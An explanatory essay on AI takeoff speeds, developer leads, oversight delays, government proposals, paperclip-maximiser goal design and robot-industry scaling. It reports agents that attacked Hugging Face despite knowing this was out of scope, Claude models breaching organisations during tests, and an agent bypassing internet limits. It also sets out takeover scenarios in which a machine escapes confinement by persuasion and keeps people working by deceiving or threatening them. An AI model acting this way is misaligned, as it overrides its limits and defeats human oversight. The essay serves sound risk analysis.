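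Hanson thought AI would transform the world more in the way that farming and industry had. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this view with gears, which helped inventors build steam engines, which led to railways. Many people contributed over a long period, and each could build on the others' work. No single inventor kept all the improvements, so none took over the economy.

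Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. He compared it with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who led the invention of the computer mouse. Engelbart hoped better computer tools would help his team build still better ones. His ideas were very influential, but other organisations developed most of them further, and his laboratory did not outgrow the rest of the industry.

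Hanson argues that a project which improves itself still has to compete with everyone else's improvements. A company that makes all its own tools loses the benefit of specialisation. If it buys tools from others and sells its own, its rivals benefit too. Grace raised a similar question about money, which people can also invest to get more of, asking why anyone would expect an explosion in intelligence when they expect only steady growth from investments. One participant replied that modern economic growth would have looked explosive to people in earlier societies, and that an AI improving its own design would be a completely new kind of investment.

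This reply shows that growth could become much faster, but not that one project would get most of it. Industrialisation made many countries richer, partly through trade and borrowed technology. To win, a single AI would need to benefit from its own improvements much more than its rivals did.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, tried to explain how one project could outrun its rivals without a sudden jump. He considered the objection that many projects would grow together through trade and copying, and argued from historical cases that a leader could still pull ahead, for example by using other people's innovations while hiding its own. He later wrote that he never finished the improved version he had planned, because he realised that the original argument "made a big mistake". Hiding innovations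 also has a drawback, since a company that sells nothing has to pay for its research in some other way.

Participants in Grace's group looked for precedents in war, and one suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states with millions of people. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had brought new diseases and that many local people had fought on their side. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too, so its takeover might look like a war between groups of people. That is a fair answer to the idea that humanity would unite against a machine. But Spanish technology, including ships, steel and firearms, had developed separately from that of their opponents for thousands of years, while AI companies work on very similar systems and the follower is usually months behind.

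The atomic bomb is a closer parallel in this respect. One participant thought that the United States could have used its first few bombs to dominate the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had survived losing vast territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that any small group within the Manhattan Project would have found it much harder to use the bomb this way.

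### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, expects growth to become very fast, but without a sudden jump. He argues that weaker versions usually come before strong ones. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, and people will already be using it to speed up research. The excellent one will then enter a world that has already changed a lot and have many slightly weaker competitors.

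In 2018 Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, many times the usual rate, so a "slow" takeoff in his sense would still be extremely fast, but people would have warning of it.

In Grace's discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would probably give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would produce only a modest part of the world's output at 10,000 times. Governments might also confiscate the property of a company that became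 rich enough to threaten them.

Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it. It might only need to overcome the armed forces of the most powerful countries, or it could take resources from others as well as producing its own. Christiano doubted that AI would be better suited to theft than to productive work, unless its abilities jumped before anyone was prepared. But he said that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly own 90% if AI research went from being a tiny part of the economy to being its most valuable part. He thought this was unlikely, and that people could make it less likely by recognising the value of AI research earlier.

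Yudkowsky argues, against the view that takeoff would be gradual, that small, continuous changes can have a sudden effect. In his debate with Hanson he used the example of the first nuclear reactor, built under Enrico Fermi in 1942. The physicists added material layer by layer. The reaction died away as long as each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, but grew by itself once each led to slightly more than one. An observer watching only the pile's size would have seen nothing unusual at that point.

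Fermi's pile is a good example for AI research, where a returns ratio slightly below 1 leads to a very different future from one slightly above it. But Fermi knew roughly where the threshold was because he had measured each stage as the pile grew. The example therefore also supports Christiano's view that weaker versions provide useful warnings, at least when somebody is measuring the right thing.

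AI development up to late 2026 looked more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. Companies sold a long series of weaker systems, and people had years to study them. Christiano's economic test is less reassuring, because AI research could speed up well before the rest of the economy does. AI systems might improve continuously inside a few companies while world output grows at almost its normal rate.

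Christiano has become much more worried. In September 2026, as he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is consistent with a belief in gradual takeoff, since people can see a danger coming and still fail to deal with it.

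### How far apart developers are

In September 2026, the lead on an index of AI models changed within about three weeks. The index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, dated 7 September, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as tied for first with 53 points. Both had come out in the first days of the month. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led with 58. This shows how briefly a leading company may stay in front, though one month is not enough to establish an average.

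Open models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. They mention it as a reason one company or state might not gain unchecked power, since others would soon have similar technology.

Four months was a small lead at the pace of 2026. The best score on Epoch's index was rising by about 14 points a year, so four months was worth just under 5 points. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each point raised research productivity by at most 9%. A developer four months ahead would therefore be at most about 50% more productive at research than its follower. That would be valuable to a company, but far from enough for it to dominate the world.

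These gaps might change during a takeoff. They are gaps between released models, and a company that expected an intelligence explosion might keep its best model for its own research. Chan and colleagues warn that because companies use new systems internally first, they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. Rivals would also have less to copy if the leader stopped selling its best models.

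The gap also depends on who speeds up. If the leader's research becomes twice as fast and its rival's does not, its lead grows by one month every month, measured in the time the rival would need to catch up. If both become twice as fast, the rival can reach the leader's present level in half the time. METR's evidence of a recent acceleration covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from the public figures whether the real lead was growing.

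### Noticing and stopping a takeoff

The people who run an AI system may be able to stop it even if it outruns its rivals. No one has had to stop an intelligence explosion, but several incidents in 2026 show how quickly AI companies noticed that their systems were doing something seriously wrong and how long they took to act.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then, a large share of the agents had been inactive for eight days. OpenAI moved to contain them and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August, 38 days after the attack began, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

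Anthropic took longer to disclose a similar problem. On 30 July it revealed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, in incidents that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest incident was therefore not public for at least three months, although the company may have known about it before disclosing it. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

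OpenAI reacted faster in September. An agent got past the limits on its internet access during a training run on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had announced a much wider pause, covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives this sequence. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed American government websites. If that was the reason, the response took weeks or months rather than five days.

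Delays like these matter more if the takeoff is fast. The next table shows how much a system's capability would grow during each delay if it rose 1,000-fold at a steady rate.

| Delay | Growth in a two-year takeoff | Growth in a two-week takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days, from the September incident to the wider pause | 5% | 12 times |
| 9 days, from the start of the July attack to OpenAI identifying its agents | 9% | 85 times |
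| 38 days, from the start of the July attack to the announced pause | 43% | The takeoff is already over |

Overseers this slow could respond to several warnings during a two-year takeoff, but in a two-week takeoff they would still be investigating the first when the system became superintelligent.

Delays could be longer than these. The Hugging Face attack had a victim who noticed it, but an AI that quietly improved itself might do nothing that an outsider would report. Ord points out that automating AI research might speed up AI's capabilities relative to safety research, discussion within the company and society's ability to respond. People would need as long as before to hold a meeting or agree on a policy, but the AI would improve much more during each day of delay.

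Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, and a company can stop a training run once it decides to. Software can also monitor other software and react within seconds. Chan and colleagues think that in digital areas such as hacking, attacks and defences might both move at the speed of AI. But they add that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee AI, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. People who do less of the research themselves may also lose the skills to spot a problem.

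Bostrom expected monitoring to be difficult because he believed in 2014 that AI research required only a personal computer. He thought governments would try to take over any project they believed was close to a takeoff, but might fail to recognise one in time. Leading AI research now needs data centres that are very hard to hide, so the main projects are easier to find. Outsiders still can't easily tell whether a data centre is serving customers or helping to design a successor AI.

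Competition makes pausing harder. A two-week pause would use up most of a three-week lead, but only about a ninth of a four-month one. The companies with the most advanced systems, which most need to be careful, may therefore have the least time to spare. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some work in 2026, but they chose what to pause and for how long.

### What researchers asked of governments

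In a paper published in September 2026, Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Company staff such as Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

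They first want governments to find out what is happening inside the companies. Developers would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Developers would also have to report incidents and explain where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Independent experts could test systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, as nuclear inspectors do at power stations. The strictest rules would apply only to the most advanced developers.

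The second request is for ways to slow or stop automated research. A government might require certain safety measures before work could continue, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. It could also limit how much AI systems may improve within a set period. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper, calls this "a speed limit on capabilities growth". Some research would have to be done on computers not connected to outside networks. Countries would share information about incidents and develop ways to check that others were keeping to any agreement to slow down.

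Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments prepare for an intelligence explosion they fail to prevent, with emergency plans for loss of control, sudden unemployment and international conflict, and better defences against biological attacks. They want legal limits on how governments themselves use AI, because a modest lead in AI could become a decisive one for a state as well as a company. They also warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research by holding back every company except one it favoured.

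The reporting rules would help most in a takeoff lasting many months. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, which would leave time for several rounds of reports. A takeoff lasting two weeks would be over before a quarterly report was due. Only measures already in force could affect it, such as isolated computers, automatic limits or a requirement to get approval before letting a system work on its successor.

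A speed limit also requires an agreed way to measure speed. Test scores can rise steadily while a system becomes much better at something the tests leave out. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to define exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun. A government could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company devotes to automated research. But this limit would weaken as the software improved, because the company could do more research with the same computing power.

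## How industry and society would be rebuilt around the goal

A machine that has surpassed its rivals and overseers still needs metal, energy and factories to make more paperclips, and Bostrom argues that it would try to acquire nearly all of them. In his 2014 book, he calls this "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine with a harmless-looking goal turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving that goal, and people lose the things they need to live.

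### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The paperclip goal has no upper limit. If the machine values the billionth clip as much as the first, the steel in a bridge is always worth more to it as clips, because it gives the bridge no value of its own. Labour has no value of its own to the machine either, so a farmer who feeds factory workers is useful only until the machine can run the factory without those workers.

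In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with important consequences for prime numbers. One correct proof would be enough, but the machine can't know in advance how much calculation a proof will take, and more computers improve its chances. In John Danaher's account of the book for IEET, a technology ethics institute, the machine turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had already described a scenario in which a superintelligence does this to solve a mathematical problem and kills the person who asked the question.

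Bostrom's machine takes the bridge because it can make paperclips from the steel, and it would leave the bridge alone if its goal gave it a reason to. It doesn't need to want to dominate anyone. That is one reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that stories like these project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's guide to this part of the book, quotes him at length.

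### Why a limited goal may not help

The obvious remedy of asking for a fixed number could still leave the machine with a reason to keep working. Suppose its only goal is to have exactly one million paperclips, and after making them it is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. Like Bostrom's machine with the 32-paperclip goal, it can count again and correct any mistake it finds. If each recount catches half of the remaining errors, the first raises its chance of success by 0.5 in a million, the second by 0.25 in a million, and so on, with gains that shrink but never reach zero.

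In Bostrom's version, the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, so the machine can keep making more in case some of the earlier ones don't count. He adds that it might build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed.

Even a tiny cost changes this. Let success be worth 1, let *d* be the machine's remaining doubt, and let each recount cost *c*. A recount is worth making only if

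*d*/2 > *c*

If *d* starts at one in a million and *c* is one in a billion, the machine recounts nine times and stops, but if *c* is zero, it never stops. The penalty for recounting has to be part of the machine's final goal. Charging it for electricity isn't enough, because it could earn or steal more money.

A deadline also gives the machine a reason to stop. If the goal is a million clips by six o'clock, nothing it does after six can affect whether it succeeded. "As soon as possible" is riskier because it sets no time after which checking is pointless. A machine with a yearly quota has another reason to stop. If it seized a country's power stations to check this year's clips, people would fight back and might ruin next year's production. That is far more likely than a miscount after thousands of checks. This reason disappears once people can no longer threaten production.

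### Goals satisfied by "enough"

This assumes the machine picks the plan with the highest expected value. Developers could instead build a "satisficer", which accepts the first plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the machine will reach 95% in a way that seems natural to people. Buying wire would meet that threshold, but taking over the steel industry might too. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of this, because so much depends on how seriously we take far-fetched possibilities. Bostrom's reply shows that a threshold permits a terrible plan, but it gives little reason to expect one from a machine that looks at simple plans first.

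*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a more general reason for concern. A running machine has far more possible futures than one that is switched off. If we shuffle which futures the machine's goal favours, the good enough ones will more often be among those it can reach only by staying on. The paper proves that this tendency holds for satisficers as well as maximisers. Like Gallow's result, though, the proof covers many possible goals, and developers train only a few of them.

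A "quantilizer" chooses at random from the best few per cent of the available plans. Suppose one plan in a million is catastrophic. Even if all the catastrophic plans are in the top 1%, a quantilizer choosing from that 1% will pick one only about once in 10,000 times. It will also usually miss the best plan. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the idea that either design is a worthwhile safeguard, because both hold back all of a system's planning, including the useful parts.

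Other designs change the target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an average result within a range. Such an agent doesn't need to be certain of the outcome, so it has less reason to keep counting. But an agent aiming for an average of one million paperclips could meet that target with a coin toss between none and two million, so a realistic target would have to cover more than the number of clips.

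*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that making each extra reward worth less won't stop an agent from collecting more, because each one still adds some value. It suggests that the total value may have to fall once the agent has more than enough. This would stop a machine with a goal of one million paperclips from making another, but the machine would still have a reason to check that it hadn't made an extra one by mistake.

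Satisfiable rewards can also make a system useless. In the experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a ceiling on the reward removed the incentive to abandon the intended task, but many of the learning agents still failed at it. They may have had little left to learn from because acting almost at random already earned nearly the full reward, though the researchers did not test this explanation. This failure is much less dangerous than the one Bostrom describes, but it gives companies a commercial reason to avoid satisfiable rewards.

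### Penalties for side effects

A participant in Grace's group proposed asking an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing more, without killing anyone or preventing the world from "going on as usual". He argued that any AI able to understand "ten paperclips" could understand the rest. Bostrom's answer to similar proposals is that the AI may understand what people meant but will act on it only if it is part of the goal. So the developers would have to write "as usual" into the goal, which is hard to define because almost everything a factory does disturbs the world slightly.

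Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein tried to define low impact in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). One of their ideas is to describe the world with a huge number of well-chosen variables and penalise the AI for changing them. But an AI that changes nothing is useless, so they suggest making specific exceptions for effects that people want, which are easier to describe than all the effects they don't want.

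Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, penalised an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Under this rule, a paperclip machine would be penalised for acquiring a steelworks, since a steelworks would help it pursue many other goals. The method produced cautious behaviour in simple grid worlds and in more complicated environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Both are far simpler than a real economy, and the review *Low impact agency* (2023) found serious problems even in defining low impact.

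Even with a good definition, developers would still have to get the AI to adopt it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) warns that knowing the right formula doesn't tell anyone how to train a system to care about it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had limited assignments and carried out the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope.

The most pessimistic result is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. This remedy is poorly suited to a self-improving machine, which keeps raising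 its own capabilities. The result doesn't establish that real goals meet the conditions, and a goal that accurately accounted for everything people value might not.

Bostrom's example proves less than it seems to, because a small penalty or a deadline is enough to stop the recounting. It is harder to get a trained system to keep such a limit through many redesigns.

### Molecular manufacturing

A machine would need a manufacturing method that no existing factory has to turn the planet into paperclips within weeks. In 2003 Bostrom expected molecular manufacturing to provide this, along with very powerful computers, weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and space probes that copy themselves. His 2002 paper describes robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or organic matter and make more of themselves. He wrote that governments would find this technology hard to control because it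 needs no rare isotopes or large, easily identified factories.

Self-copying matters so much to the scenario because repeated doubling adds up quickly. A robot weighing a trillionth of a gram would have to double about 80 times to become a million tonnes of robots. If it doubled every 20 minutes, as some bacteria can in ideal conditions, this would take just over a day. Bacteria never get near that total because they run out of food. Small robots would face the same shortage, and would also have to get rid of the heat they produced.

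Nobody has built a machine like this, and building one is the most speculative physical step in the story. Bostrom cites Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology, but he doesn't explain how a superintelligence would get from existing laboratory equipment to the first working device, or how many failed attempts it would need.

### Money, people and robots

A machine could also start with ordinary means. Two of the superpowers in *Superintelligence 8*, hacking and economic productivity, could bring in hardware and funds. A capable AI could sell software, trade or run an online business. It would need to hire people or companies to sign contracts and hold property for it, but each supplier would see only its own order. None of this requires new physics, but it does assume that an AI could do it all without attracting attention.

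People would do the physical work at first, and the AI would depend on them until robots could replace them. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because the base was so small. They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited.

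Building factories would be the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. The second delay would be the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers got the entire existing supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

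If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck. To make 10 million a year, the industry would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them. A rich enough company could hire that many people, so time is a bigger obstacle than staff.

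Building one robot for each of a billion workers would take a century at a constant 10 million a year, but less than seven years if output doubled every year.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their figures are therefore a good guide to the start of the process but a poor one to what a superintelligence could do later.

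### How fast automated industry could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes this feedback. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If machines do all the labour, growth depends on how quickly the stock of machines, buildings and equipment can reproduce itself. If each dollar's worth of this stock produces *g* dollars' worth of new stock a year, after allowing for everything its suppliers use, and all of it goes back into production, the stock doubles every 0.69/*g* years.

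Binder calculates a doubling time of about a year with existing production methods. In the third part of the series, he considers changes including cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the most favourable production methods of any period since 1947. With these changes, his central estimate for *g* is between 1 and 2, so the stock doubles every four to eight months.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Ten doublings | Main assumption |
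|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arms made each year | 98 months | 82 years | The 2022–2025 trend continues |
| Four-legged robots made each year | 5–8 months | 4–7 years | Demand surges as it does in wartime |
| Automated economy, existing methods | About 1 year | 10 years | Machines replace all human labour |
| Automated economy, faster methods | 4–8 months | 3–7 years | Industry also reorganises itself for growth |

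Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, but doesn't show that anyone will build one. To reach maximum growth, today's economy would first have to make fewer consumer goods and more machines and metals. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Much of this disagreement is about whether machines will replace all human labour, which Binder assumes.

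Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, also discusses the case for doubling every week. No large industry has ever grown nearly that fast. In the Second World War, when the American government could redirect whole industries, production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months.

Energy would also limit growth on Earth. People use roughly 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet, so after 13 doublings industry would use about as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Turning the planet into paperclips would take many more doublings. The machine would have to use energy much more efficiently, expand into space or grow more slowly.

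### Chips, memory and electricity

The automated economy in these estimates needs computers to do the thinking for every job people do now. Chan and colleagues roughly estimated that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. With the same computing power per worker, replacing a billion workers would take 50 times as many chips, or nearly six doublings. Many jobs might need less computing than research does.

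A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had thought that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year with current technology could be difficult, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and in 2026 three companies made nearly all of it. Filling a sudden order for 50 times as much would require new factories.

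Electricity may be harder still. Binder calculates that, with current technology, energy production limits growth more than any other sector, because its equipment takes so long to produce enough energy to pay for its own replacement. Data centres were already meeting local opposition in 2026, and an AI trying to double the electricity supply every year would meet much more. It could avoid some of it by building in remote places or under a government that ignored objections.

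None of these shortages is permanent. In a Forethought interview, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier either. But each shortage lasts months or years, longer than the days or weeks the scenario allows.

### What would change for firms, workers and governments

Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labour. Firms that let AI design products and plan production would have an advantage over those that didn't. Managers and office staff could lose their jobs, while builders and electricians became scarce. Governments would keep most of their power, because people would still run the power stations and could stop running them. There are good arguments that this phase would happen, since it extends what companies already do with AI, but not that it would happen everywhere at once.

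In the second phase, automated factories and robots produce more of themselves. Wages would matter less to firms than land, energy and machines, and most people's income would depend on what they owned or what their government gave them. A review of Bostrom's book on the website Fourmilab compares workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The comparison works only if people lose the power to vote and own shares, which horses never had. Binder's estimates support the growth in this phase, assuming the robots are good enough. His tables don't cover what would happen to people, which is a political question.

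Governments would find it hard to stay out. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its economy every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would overtake the rest of the world combined within two years and produce about 90% of the total after five. Binder argues that such competition makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth. Forethought's researchers discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage, since a state that lost the race to AGI could still win the race to build factories. An AI with an arbitrary goal could benefit from this competition even if it did nothing to start it.

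The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, much as Bostrom imagined it in 2003. Production might then need few of today's firms, supply chains or workers. Whether governments still existed would depend on who controlled the machinery. Descriptions of this phase are extrapolations from technology that nobody has made, as are descriptions of the conversion of the whole planet that follows in the paperclip story.

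### Physical delays and the order of events

A critic could accept that machines will become superintelligent and still object that thinking can't speed up physical work very much. If a factory takes two months to design and eight to build, instant design saves only a fifth of the time. The United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry, even under wartime pressure and with almost unlimited government money. Gaining new knowledge involves similar delays because, as Benthall argued, a machine can't improve its predictions without limit just by modifying itself.

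A better planner can avoid some of these delays by running experiments side by side, choosing the most informative ones and converting existing factories instead of building new ones. After the invasion of Ukraine, small workshops expanded production of simple attack drones to more than two million a year without waiting for large factories. A superintelligence might be very good at finding other products that small workshops can quickly make in large numbers. But it's hard to see how it could replace the world's mines and power stations within a week, unless molecular manufacturing turned out to be quick to develop.

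The more serious reply is that the machine could take control before it starts production. It might need only enough influence over governments, companies or weapons to stop people from interfering, and it could then build factories as fast as physics allowed. If it values paperclips equally no matter when it makes them, a ten-year delay would matter little, because it would lose only 0.001% of a million years of production.

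In Bostrom's 2003 account, however, the weapons that could disarm a nuclear power come from molecular manufacturing, so control by that route depends on a production technology. Persuasion doesn't require that technology, and Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might talk its handlers into releasing it, citing Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment. A person played the AI in that experiment, so it shows that people can give in to arguments, but it shows very little about how a machine would gain control of a country.

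A machine that took control early would still depend on people. Until robots could run the mines, the grid and the chip factories, killing everyone would cut off its electricity and spare parts. On the published estimates, this dependence could last for years, even after a takeoff of only days. The machine would have to keep people working for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them, and they could do it serious damage if they found out what it was doing.
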